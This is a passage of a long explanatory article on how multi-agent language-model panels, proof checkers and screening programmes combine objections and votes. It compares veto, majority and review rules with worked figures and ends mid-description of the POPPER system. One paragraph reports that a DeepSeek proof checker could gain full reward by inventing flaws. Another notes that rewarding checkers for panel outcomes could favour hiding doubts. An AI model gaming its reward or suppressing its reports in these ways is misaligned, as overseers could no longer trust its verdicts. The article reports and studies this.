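| Method | GSM8K: right majority kept | GSM8K: right minority recovered | AMC: right majority kept | AMC: right minority recovered |
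|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A model judges the full solutions | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| A model solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% | 75.0% | 3.6% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

AgentAuditor thus wrongly overruled 2.7% of the correct majorities on GSM8K and 8.3% on AMC. Whether it still improves accuracy overall depends on how often the majority is wrong. On GSM8K, it does if there is at least one recoverable minority for every 24 correct majorities ($65.35 / 2.72 \approx 24$). The model that judged full solutions would need about three such minorities for every two correct majorities, a ratio that only a very poor panel would produce. On AMC, AgentAuditor needs one for every ten.

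Better models produce fewer wrong majorities to overrule. On GSM8K, the gain over a majority vote was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a weak 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen2.5-7B, whose majority was already right more than 92% of the time. Yang and colleagues add that the method can do little if every agent makes the same mistake or none reaches the right answer. The auditor compares arguments the agents have already written and can't look anything up.

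### Letting specialists abstain

A dissenting vote is hard to interpret if the agent had to vote on something outside its specialty. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) therefore lets the specialists in its system, CAMP, stay neutral. An agent acting as attending physician reads a hospital note, makes a first judgement on each candidate diagnosis, and picks three specialists to suit the patient. Each specialist votes to keep or refuse each diagnosis, or stays neutral, and supports the vote with a quotation from the note. When CAMP asked an addiction specialist about a narrowed artery in the neck, for example, neutral was the only sensible vote.

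What happens next depends on the pattern of votes:

- If at least two specialists vote to keep a diagnosis and none refuses it, CAMP accepts it. If at least two refuse it and none keeps it, CAMP rejects it.
- If at least two are neutral and nobody disagrees, CAMP falls back on the attending physician's first judgement.
- If one specialist votes to keep it and another to refuse it, the attending physician reads all the quotations and arguments and decides, without being bound by the count.

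In one case, two specialists rejected a diagnosis of mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, because the patient had no signs of inflammation elsewhere in the body and a scan showed no abscess. The third voted to keep it because the breast was red and swollen. The attending physician sided with the third, reasoning that an abscess and a fever appear only in more advanced mastitis. The diagnosis was correct, so a rule that rejected any diagnosis with a contrary finding would have wrongly rejected this one.

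Lu and colleagues compared CAMP with other methods on 2,000 notes from a hospital in Boston. The scores are out of 100 and fall when a system accepts wrong diagnoses or rejects right ones. The "critic" design adds one agent that challenges the first prediction.

| Model | One agent | Majority vote | Critic | CAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.7 | 85.8 | 83.1 | 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8 | 74.0 | 75.6 | 82.2 |
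| Gemma-3-27B | 81.1 | 78.2 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

CAMP was the most consistent method, though the critic did slightly better on Gemma. With the newer GPT-5.4, CAMP scored 91.3 against 90.0 for a single agent. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from arbitration, because CAMP also chooses specialists for each patient and lets them abstain. The attending physician rescued a correct diagnosis in the mastitis case, but we can't tell from one case how often it overrules a majority that was right.

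Adding a critic does not always help. With Llama and Gemma, the critic raised the score by more than four points. With GPT-OSS-20B, the score barely changed, but the share of patients whose diagnoses were all correct, with none added, fell from 60% to 47%.

### Opponents and altered cases

*Dialectic-Med* (Lu and Su, 2026) gives its challenger a more definite task. It takes from Popper the idea that a diagnosis should survive serious attempts to refute it. A proponent agent proposes a diagnosis from a medical image, an opponent uses a module to search the image for regions that contradict the diagnosis, and a mediator settles the dispute.

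The opponent has to point to a place in the image so that another agent or a doctor can check the objection, which meets the standard Popper set with his white ravens. An objection that can be checked may still be weak evidence. In Lu and Su's example, an opponent argues that pneumonia should have produced a cloudy area, but that the costophrenic angle (the corner of the lung just above the diaphragm) is sharp. A sharp angle mainly counts against fluid around the lung, and many patients with pneumonia have no such fluid, so the finding is only weak evidence against pneumonia. The absence of a cloudy area would be much stronger evidence.

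Perhaps for this reason, Dialectic-Med doesn't let the opponent reject a diagnosis. The mediator puts both sides' claims into a weighted consensus graph and draws the final diagnosis from it. The search follows Popper's principle of falsification, but the system still combines the evidence by consensus. Lu and Su report the best results to date on three sets of image questions, and explanations that were 12.5% more faithful to the evidence than those of single agents. A single agent lacks all three roles, so that comparison can't show how much the opponent contributed.

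*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which specialist agents test a diagnosis by changing the case, much as teachers of medicine ask students how a diagnosis would change if an important symptom were absent. A specialist removes or alters a finding in the written case, and the system measures how much the model's confidence in the diagnosis changes, which the paper calls the counterfactual probability gap. If confidence in appendicitis stays the same after an agent deletes the pain on the lower right side, that pain wasn't supporting the diagnosis. The specialists use these results in their discussion, but they don't have to agree, because a judge agent makes the final decision.

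The gap is useful for identifying which findings a diagnosis depends on, but it is a poor measure of a finding's strength. In the earlier calculation, the panel voted six to three, and a negative hCG report with a 1% error rate then lowered the probability of ectopic pregnancy from 93% to 11%, a gap of 82 points. After a unanimous vote of nine independent agents, the same report lowered it from 99.95% to 95%, a gap of only 5 points, although the likelihood ratio was the same. A panel that ranked findings by the gap would therefore tend to overlook contrary evidence when it was most confident.

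The gap also reflects what the model has learned about a disease, which may be wrong. If it has learned that appendicitis always causes fever, deleting the fever will sharply change its confidence, and the test will seem to confirm that the fever matters.

Across three sets of cases, the method had the highest average accuracy with each of seven models. With Llama-3.1-8B it averaged 39.0%, 13.2 points above the same model reasoning alone, while a small medical model gained only 2.2 points. The specialists changed wrong diagnoses to right ones more often than the reverse. Two physicians also preferred the system's reasoning to that of a single model, though both were co-authors of the paper.

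### A challenger that can order tests

All the systems above work from a fixed set of notes or images. Microsoft's MAI-DxO can question the patient and order tests, so a doubt about the leading diagnosis can lead to new evidence. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, described an early version, in which one language model plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
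- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best separate the leading hypotheses.
- Dr. Challenger points out contradictory evidence and possible anchoring bias, the tendency to cling to a first impression, and proposes tests that could falsify the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the tests exist and that the reasoning is consistent.

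After a debate, the panel agrees on whether to ask a question, order tests or give a final diagnosis. Dr. Challenger can propose a test that would refute the leading diagnosis but can't reject it alone. Only Dr. Stewardship has a veto, which applies to tests.

Nori and colleagues tried the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The panel starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the whole case and reveals a finding only when the panel requests it. If the panel orders a test that isn't in the published case, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies found a possible problem in only eight.

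Contrary evidence is far more reliable in this test than in a hospital, because blood samples can't be swapped and the gatekeeper has access to the correct diagnosis when it makes up a result. A panel that dropped every diagnosis at the first contradiction would lose less accuracy on this test than with real patients.

OpenAI's o3 model alone was right in 78.6% of cases and ordered tests costing an average of $7,850. With the panel, it was right in 79.9% at a cost of $2,397, or in 85.5% at $7,184 when Nori and colleagues set the system up for the greatest accuracy. Most of the accuracy thus came from the model, and the panel's clearest contribution was cutting the cost by more than two-thirds while keeping accuracy about the same. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel, and the average gain across models was 11 percentage points.

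Microsoft published a larger claim in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) summarised the claim as the system being more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

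The gap between 83% and 36% compares a whole system with a doctor, so it provides little evidence about any one of the five roles. The comparison with o3 alone is closer to what a designer needs, but Nori and colleagues attribute the gains over o3 to the set of roles, the cost estimates and the combining of several responses. Measuring Dr. Challenger's effect would require running the same panel with that role removed and everything else unchanged. None of the comparisons above does this, so they can't show that looking for contrary evidence made the diagnoses more accurate.

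### What one objection can do

One recent system does give the power of veto to something other than cost. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ECMR*, built a controller that decides after every step whether a panel should challenge its answer, verify it, hear both sides or stop. It tries to detect agreement that rests on a single repeated argument. For this it calculates

$$r = g\,(1-H)\,(1-I)$$

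where $g$ is the probability the panel gives its leading answer, $H$ measures how varied the supporting arguments are, and $I$ measures how independent the evidence is, all on a scale from 0 to 1. If a panel is 95% sure but its support scores only 0.2 for variety and 0.1 for independence, the risk is $0.95 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.68$. With scores of 0.8 and 0.7, it drops to 0.06. A trained component adjusts this figure using past results. If the risk is too high, it forbids the panel to stop, and the discussion goes on until the risk falls or the budget runs out.

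ECMR correctly answered 84.9% of 9,000 questions about medicine, law and finance, against 62.1% for a single direct answer. The same agents and actions on a fixed schedule, which are a fairer comparison, scored about 80%. Confident answers that were wrong or lacked support fell from 22% to 17%. Without the component that can forbid stopping, accuracy fell by 5.6 points and the share of such answers rose by 9 points. These results are evidence for a veto on ending the search, though ECMR had the largest computing budget of the methods tested. They don't bear on whether one objection should be enough to reject an answer.

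| System | What a contrary finding can do | What makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| AgentAuditor | Eliminate a branch, however many agents took it | An auditor model that compares the branches |
| CAMP | Send a disputed diagnosis to arbitration | The attending-physician agent |
| Dialectic-Med | Count against the diagnosis in a weighted graph | The mediator agent |
| Counterfactual panel | Influence the specialists' discussion | The judge agent |
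| MAI-DxO | Prompt a further test | The consensus of five roles |
| ECMR | Keep the discussion going | A program that adds up the support for each answer |

None of these six systems applies a veto rule to answers. AgentAuditor comes closest, because one false step in the arithmetic can eliminate an answer that most of the agents gave. But it always picks one of the branches, so if the woman in the example had a kidney stone and no agent had proposed it, AgentAuditor would still return ectopic pregnancy or appendicitis.

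The other five systems reweigh the evidence or look for more of it. That suits findings that may be wrong, provided the weighing is good. In most of these systems, a language model does the weighing by reading the arguments. Kawada and Kellis's experiments are a reason for caution, because the models in them gave their earlier answers too little weight. Only ECMR does the weighing with a program, which keeps a running score for each answer and adds a separate term for an outside check, so a designer can at least see how many votes one check is worth.

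## Rejecting an answer on a single objection

Developers of systems that check mathematical proofs use a veto rule because one false step can invalidate a whole proof. Several checkers read the proof, and the system accepts it only if none of them reports an error. Whether this works better than a majority vote depends on how often each checker finds a real error and how often it objects to a correct proof.

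### What five checkers do to the two error rates

Suppose $n$ independent checkers examine an answer. Each objects to a wrong answer with probability $d$ and to a right one with probability $f$. All of them miss a wrong answer with probability $(1-d)^n$, so a veto rule has these rejection rates:

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{wrong}) = 1-(1-d)^n \qquad P(\text{reject} \mid \text{right}) = 1-(1-f)^n$$

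Take five checkers that each catch 30% of wrong answers and object to 5% of right ones:

| Rule | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 30% | 5% |
| Majority (three or more of five object) | 16% | 0.1% |
| Two or more of five object | 47% | 2.3% |
| Veto (one or more of five objects) | 83% | 23% |

A majority vote catches fewer wrong answers than a single checker does, because each checker catches less than half of them. This is Condorcet's theorem in reverse, and adding checkers lowers the majority's catch rate further. With nine checkers, a majority vote catches 10% of wrong answers. Rejecting on any single objection catches 96%, but it also rejects 37% of right answers.

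Voting fails here because it gives an objection and a silence the same weight. An objection is six times as probable if the answer is wrong as if it is right (30% against 5%), while a silence is only about 1.4 times as probable if the answer is right (95% against 70%), because the checker misses most errors. By the arithmetic for weighing votes, one objection from such a checker outweighs five silences.

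Language models can be lenient judges. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. They needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

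They also found that 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable. A rule that requires ten approvals treats a missing verdict as an objection, whereas a rule that requires four objections ignores it. The first rule did worse because it rejected valid feedback when judges failed to answer in the right format, even though the two rules look almost equivalent.

### When the veto is worth its false rejections

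Let $w$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $A$ the cost of a false acceptance and $R$ the cost of a false rejection. Compared with accepting every answer, a veto prevents some false acceptances and causes some false rejections. Leaving aside the cost of running the checkers, it pays when

$$\frac{w}{1-w} \times \frac{A}{R} \; > \; \frac{1-(1-f)^n}{1-(1-d)^n}$$

For the five checkers above, the right-hand side is 0.27. When half of all answers are wrong, the veto is worth using if a false acceptance is at least 0.27 times as bad as a false rejection. When 10% are wrong, a false acceptance has to be at least about 2.4 times as bad.

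But rejecting an answer on one objection is harder to justify when the alternative is to require two. The two rules differ only when exactly one of the five checkers objects, which happens for 36% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Exactly one objection therefore raises the odds that the answer is wrong by a factor of only 1.8. If 10% of answers were wrong to begin with, an answer with one objection is still 84% likely to be right. Rejecting it makes sense only if accepting a wrong answer is more than five times as bad as rejecting a right one.

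Of 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong, the veto rejects 83 wrong answers and 204 right ones. Only 2.4% of the answers it accepts are wrong. The majority vote rejects 16 wrong answers and one right one, and 8.5% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

Rejecting an answer on a single objection works less well when errors are rare, because a larger share of the rejections are false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested AI systems that check whether citations are genuine by looking them up in several databases. The systems tended to flag a citation as soon as one database returned no match, which is weak evidence that a citation is false because no database covers everything. They caught 97% to 99% of the bad citations but also flagged 43% to 48% of the good ones. A cautious rule-based checker caught 82% of the bad citations and flagged 5% of the good ones. With the same databases and matching method,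 changing the rule for combining the results changed the false alarm rate about 15-fold. If 2% of citations were bad, about one in four of the rule-based checker's flags would be correct, compared with one in 24 of the AI systems' flags.

If the system can write another answer after a rejection, rejecting a right answer takes extra time but doesn't make the final answer less accurate. With the five checkers above and 10% of answers wrong, the system needs an average of 1.4 attempts to produce one that passes. It can also stop checking an answer at the first objection. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that this reduces the number of checks without changing which answers pass. By the paper's formula, a wrong answer would need 2.8 checks on average and a right one 4.5.

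Retrying doesn't help if a checker rejects everything. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked models to write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. Programs that rejected every submission for their task accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections. One such program on a veto panel would block every answer, while a panel of five that decides by majority could still accept answers with two of them. A designer can detect these programs by testing each one on an answer known to be right.

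### Checkers that miss the same errors

The formulas above assume that the checkers err independently. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) drops that assumption and gives each wrong answer its own probability of passing a checker. Some errors are obvious to nearly every checker and others to almost none. The wrong answers that get past four checkers are mostly the hard-to-detect kind, so the fifth checker is less likely to catch them than to catch an error that hasn't been checked yet.

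With a correlation of 0.3 between the checkers' verdicts on answers of each kind, Han's model gives the following figures for the same five checkers:

| Rule | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 26% | 2.9% |
| Two or more object | 42% | 6.3% |
| Veto | 64% | 14% |

The veto catches fewer errors than before, but it also rejects fewer right answers because the checkers' false alarms overlap. The majority now catches more errors because several checkers notice the same obvious ones. The veto is still much better at finding errors, though its advantage is smaller.

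Adding checkers can't fix a blind spot they all share. If every checker misses the same fifth of the errors, the veto catches at most 80% of errors, while its false rejections continue to grow with each checker added. Han also shows that extra checkers can eventually make the accepted answers less accurate. This happens when wrong answers that almost always pass outnumber right answers that almost always pass.

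Repeated checks by the same checker can be far from independent. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had a trained proof checker assess each of 94 proofs eight times and accepted a proof only if all eight checks approved. This rule rejected 85.0% of invalid proofs, up from 77.0% with a single check, and accepted 79.4% of valid ones, down from 81.4%. Eight independent checks with the same error rates would have rejected nearly every invalid proof but accepted only 19% of the valid ones. Repeating the check made little difference because the checker mostly gave the same verdict each time.

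Han recommends making the checkers less alike, for example by using another model family or an outside tool, before adding more of them. A designer can estimate how correlated the checkers are by collecting two verdicts on each of a set of wrong answers. The wrong answers should come from the system's own model, because a checker may be good at finding other models' mistakes but poor at finding those it would make itself. Han cites Tsui's finding that 14 open models failed to correct 64.5% of their own errors on average, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

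### Pessimistic verification of proofs

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested the veto rule on proofs written by language models. They compared three ways of arranging the checks, all of which reject a proof if any check finds an error:

- In the simple version, a model reads the whole proof several times.
- In the vertical version, a program cuts the proof into short pieces, and the model examines each piece closely.
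- In the progressive version, the model checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. The system drops a proof once a round finds an error, so it spends the closer checks only on proofs that have survived the earlier ones.

On 300 graded solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the simple version found more errors as the number of checks grew. A majority vote over repeated checks barely changed the results. A likely reason is that a vote catches only the errors that most checks detect, and a single check usually detects those already.

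GPT-5-mini accepted 92.3% of the correct proofs with a single check and 85.7% with the progressive version. Its balanced score, which combines the rates of correct verdicts on right and wrong proofs, rose from 0.780 to 0.849, which implies that it went from catching about 68% of wrong proofs to about 84%. The score weights right and wrong proofs equally, however many there are of each. If only 10% of proofs were wrong, the change would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong proof were at least 3.6 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

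The loss of correct proofs may be smaller than it appears. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases in which the progressive version had rejected a proof that the human graders had marked as correct:

| Model | Found a critical error | Found a minor error | Objection was nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

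Eight of the ten proofs that Gemini 3 Pro rejected had critical errors that the graders had missed. The small Qwen model also rejected proofs on a single objection, but 18 of its 20 objections were nonsense. Whether one objection should be enough to reject a proof therefore depends on the model, even when the instructions are identical. The review covered only a few proofs, all of them rejected. If the graders also missed errors in proofs that the models accepted, the models catch a smaller share of errors than the scores suggest.

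The veto also helped a system write better proofs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points on the 2025 Olympiad when it answered directly, 17 when it revised its proofs after simple checks, and 22 with progressive checks. Each score comes from one attempt at six problems, so the differences are uncertain. Progressive checks used about a quarter less computation than simple checks, though both used far more than answering directly.

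### Checking small pieces, and choosing a softer threshold

Cutting a proof at fixed places can separate a claim from its assumptions. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) instead had a model rewrite each proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that any results the module relies on are correct. A further step filters out minor objections. The system repeats the whole procedure several times and rejects the proof if any run rejects it.

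In one proof, an early result showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as meaning that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign. A set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first statement but not the second. The mistake is easy to miss in a long argument, but it was easier to see once the rewritten proof placed the earlier result next to the later step.

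Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 research-level proofs in which expert referees had found 24 errors. One run found 66% of the errors, while the same model reading the original proofs found 54%. About three-quarters of each method's objections matched a referee's. More runs raised the figure to 71% with the modules but hardly changed it for the original proofs, so the form of the proof mattered more than the number of checks. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected mistakes, both methods missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs. They also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, although some of these may have pointed to real errors that the authors hadn't reported.

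Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, looked for instructions that would help smaller models find errors and arrived at 12, each suited to different mistakes. One tells the model to try to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs repairs. This makes use of small models' tendency to fill gaps in a proof without mentioning them. An open model with 120 billion parameters found nearly all of 140 known errors using the 12 instructions together, compared with 108 using only the strictest one.

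Used alone, these instructions rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so Naik and colleagues didn't give each of them a veto. Their final system uses a revised set of instructions to check each proof 12 times, and accepts it if it passes at least eight checks. Rejecting a proof therefore takes five objections, compared with one under a veto and seven under a majority vote. The combination improved average accuracy on right and wrong proofs by up to 9.1 percentage points and reduced both kinds of error. As with Jain and colleagues' judges, the best threshold lay between the two extremes, and finding it required labelled examples.

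### Checking the objection before acting on it

A system can check whether an objection is sound instead of requiring more objections. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a proof checker for the Chinese company DeepSeek, at first rewarding it for giving each proof the same score as a human expert. The checker could get the full reward for a flawed proof by inventing a flaw, as long as the score was right. They therefore trained another model to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Adding its judgement to the reward raised the average quality of the checker's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as judged by that same model, without changing the accuracy of the scores.

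DeepSeek's procedure for labelling new proofs combines a search for objections with a vote on each one:

1. The checker examines the proof many times.
2. Whenever it reports a flaw, other runs assess the report, and the flaw counts only if a majority of them confirm it.
3. If enough reports that give the proof its lowest score survive this vote, the proof receives that score. If no report of a flaw survives, the proof passes.
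4. In the remaining cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to a human expert.

A majority vote makes sense in step 2 because judging a specific objection is easier than finding it. Most checkers may overlook a division by zero in line 40 but recognise it when someone points it out. Popper's rule for accepting observations has the same form, since investigators agree on a finding before they apply it to the theory.

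Reviewing objections before acting on them can greatly reduce the number of right answers rejected. In the earlier example, five checkers each catch 30% of errors and object to 5% of right answers. Suppose a reviewer independently confirms 90% of the objections to wrong answers and 20% of the objections to right ones. A veto that needs one confirmed objection then rejects 4.9% of right answers instead of 23%, while the share of wrong answers it catches falls only from 83% to 79%.

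An objection can also be true without being a reason for rejection. Kong and colleagues had experts separate fatal errors from those a small correction could fix. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about notation or a step that mathematicians normally leave out. A reviewer therefore has to confirm both that the flaw exists and that it makes the proof fail. Even when GPT-5.5 was right to reject a proof, it often gave the wrong reason. It rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its account of the error matched the experts' for only 55.1% of all the invalid proofs.

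In its hardest tests, DeepSeek's system used objections to revise proofs, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed 64 checks in a row. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a correct proof would pass all 64 only about 4% of the time. Yet the system produced proofs that passed, and human experts confirmed complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. The false alarm rate on these proofs must therefore have been far below 5%, or the false alarms must have clustered on the same proofs instead of occurring independently.

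### When voters anticipate the veto

So far, each checker has reported what it found without considering the effect of its report. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that a unanimity rule can backfire if voters do consider the effect of their votes. The paper models a jury that convicts only if every juror votes guilty, so any one juror can block a conviction. Each juror wants the jury to reach the right verdict and has a private impression of the evidence that is more likely right than wrong.

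When conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote guilty. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent can therefore assume that everyone else has seen signs of guilt. If they are voting honestly, their combined impressions outweigh the juror's own, so it is rational to vote guilty too. But the others can reason in the same way, and a unanimous verdict is then much weaker evidence of guilt than it seems. In the model, as the jury grows, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant falls to zero under majority rule but not under unanimity.

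The same model applies to five checkers whose private impressions are each right 70% of the time, when half the answers are right and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. If all five report honestly, a veto accepts only 0.2% of wrong answers but rejects 83% of right ones. If they vote strategically, a checker who privately thinks the answer is wrong still approves it 58% of the time. The system then accepts 18% of wrong answers and rejects 49% of right ones. An honest majority vote would accept 16% of wrong answers and reject 16% of right ones, so the strategic veto does worse on both, even though a veto is meant to keep wrong answers out.

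Most AI checkers don't meet the model's conditions. A checker that receives a proof and an instruction to find errors usually isn't told how many other checkers there are or what one objection will do. The problem could arise if a designer tells the checkers about the rule and asks them to help the panel reach the right decision, or if a developer rewards them in training for the panel's result instead of their own reports. In the second case, training could favour checkers that don't report doubts, even if none of them reasons about the vote. It is safer to ask each checker for specific findings, reward it for their accuracy, and let a separate program apply the threshold.

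The jurors in the basic model also can't show one another their evidence. A checker that can point to a false step gives the other checkers something to verify, so it doesn't have to defer to their approval of the answer.

### Two readers for one mammogram

Breast screening programmes have used a similar rule on a large scale. In many of them, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). The answer being tested is that the woman shows no sign of cancer, and a reader objects by marking the image as suspicious. A false acceptance is a missed cancer, and a false rejection is a healthy woman recalled for further tests.

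*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports the results of recalling a woman if either of two readers objects. The readers did not see each other's assessments of the 99,013 mammograms.

| | First reader alone | Either reader |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 (3.0%) | 3,540 (3.6%) |
| Cancers found | 616 | 698 |
| Healthy women recalled | 2,312 | 2,842 |

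The second reader found 82 more cancers and caused 530 more unnecessary recalls, about 6.5 for each additional cancer. Setting aside the cost of the second reading, the rule is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than 6.5 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. That judgment is easy to accept because a recall leads to more images or a biopsy, not directly to treatment. The rule would be much harder to defend if one suspicious reading sent a woman straight to surgery.

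Many programmes nevertheless add a step between the objection and the recall. When the readers disagree, they discuss the case (consensus) or another radiologist decides (arbitration). European guidelines suggest one or the other, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. It cites studies in which double reading without this step led to more recalls than single reading, while double reading with it led to fewer.

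The effect on recalls varies. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, double reading with consensus would have raised referrals slightly, from 1.24% to 1.36%. The 148 extra referrals would have found 37 more cancers, raising the share of cancers detected from 63.9% to 68.6%. That is three unnecessary referrals per extra cancer, about half as many as under the either-reader rule above, though the studies covered different programmes.

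A group can also discuss a correct objection and reject it. In the same study, one reader marked a mammogram as suspicious, the consensus reading dismissed it, and the woman's cancer appeared before her next screening. Robinson and Johnston, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), reviewed 815 disputed cases from one unit in Northern Ireland. The consensus meetings recalled 312 of the women, and 40 of those had cancer. The other 503 avoided further tests, but the abstract doesn't report how many of them later developed cancer. Two studies cited in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer* found more cancers between screenings among women cleared by a consensus meeting than among women cleared by both readers.

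Readers now also use software. An early British trial, run in 2006 and 2007 and summarised in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, found that one reader with detection software caught about as many cancers as two readers (7.02 and 7.06 per 1,000 women) but recalled more women (3.9% against 3.4%).

Newer programmes usually let AI refer a case for discussion but leave the recall decision to people. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result. The case went to a consensus meeting if either radiologist was suspicious or if the AI gave the image its highest risk score. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that Germany's screening programme already sent a case to a consensus conference when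 one radiologist found it suspicious, and recalled the woman only if the suspicion remained afterwards.

In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI read the mammograms first. Blackstone (2026), in *AI Reads First*, a physician's newsletter, reports that this approach found 29% more cancers without more false alarms. A stricter threshold alone would normally increase both cancers found and false alarms, so the AI must have added information or directed the radiologists' attention better. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if the AI had a veto. England started a larger trial in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

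### Sending the case to a person

Instead of accepting or rejecting an answer, a system can refer it for review, for example to a consensus meeting or to DeepSeek's human experts. Let $C$ be the loss from a review and $p$ the probability that the answer is wrong given the objections so far. The expected loss is $pA$ from accepting the answer and $(1-p)R$ from rejecting it. If the reviewer always decides correctly, the system should refer the answer when $C$ is smaller than both.

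Suppose again that 10% of answers are wrong and that five independent checkers each object to 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A false acceptance adds ten hours of work, a false rejection adds five, and a review adds one.

| Objections | Probability that the answer is wrong | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of rejecting | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 0.2 hours | 4.9 hours | Accept |
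| One | 16% | 1.6 hours | 4.2 hours | Refer |
| Two | 62% | 6.2 hours | 1.9 hours | Refer |
| Three | 93% | 9.3 hours | 0.4 hours | Reject |

For 1,000 answers, this policy loses about 440 hours, including the time spent on 269 reviews. Rejecting at two objections without any reviews loses 630 hours, a majority vote loses 840, and accepting everything loses 1,000. The veto loses almost 1,190 hours, more than having no checkers, because it rejects 204 right answers.

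The advantage disappears once a review takes more than about two hours, and the system then does better to accept answers with one objection and reject those with two. Reviewer mistakes also reduce the gain, especially if the reviewer tends to side with the four checkers that found nothing. The system should therefore send the reviewer the objection and the step it concerns, but not the number of approvals.

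## AI systems that test scientific hypotheses

Scientific hypotheses are usually harder to refute than proofs, which a single division by zero can invalidate. For example, many measurements can fail to support the claim that a gene helps control the immune system without refuting it, because the gene might act only in certain cells or the measurements might be poor. Several teams have nevertheless built AI systems for science around falsification. These systems differ in what they reject and what evidence they require.

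*AIGS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes Baby-AIGS, an early system that runs machine-learning experiments. When an experiment gives a notable result, one agent proposes which part of the method caused it. The system then checks the proposal by removing that part and rerunning the experiment. If the result stays the same, the explanation was wrong. Baby-AIGS can therefore reject its own hypothesis because of a new experiment, which is close to what Popper meant by a test. Its findings were not as good as those of experienced researchers.

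### How POPPER turns tests into a verdict

POPPER, a system named after the philosopher, works with hypotheses written in ordinary language. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, tried it on claims such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2", a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The system proceeds in rounds:

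1. A design agent proposes a measurable consequence and a way to test it. It sees which columns the available datasets contain, but not the data.
2. Another model scores how relevant the test is to the hypothesis and discards it if the score is too low.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis. It returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the effect under test doesn't exist.
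4. A program converts the p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that it can multiply from round to round. If the running total reaches 10, POPPER declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise it tries another test, up to a limit of three or five.

The totals in the paper's examples match the conversion

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

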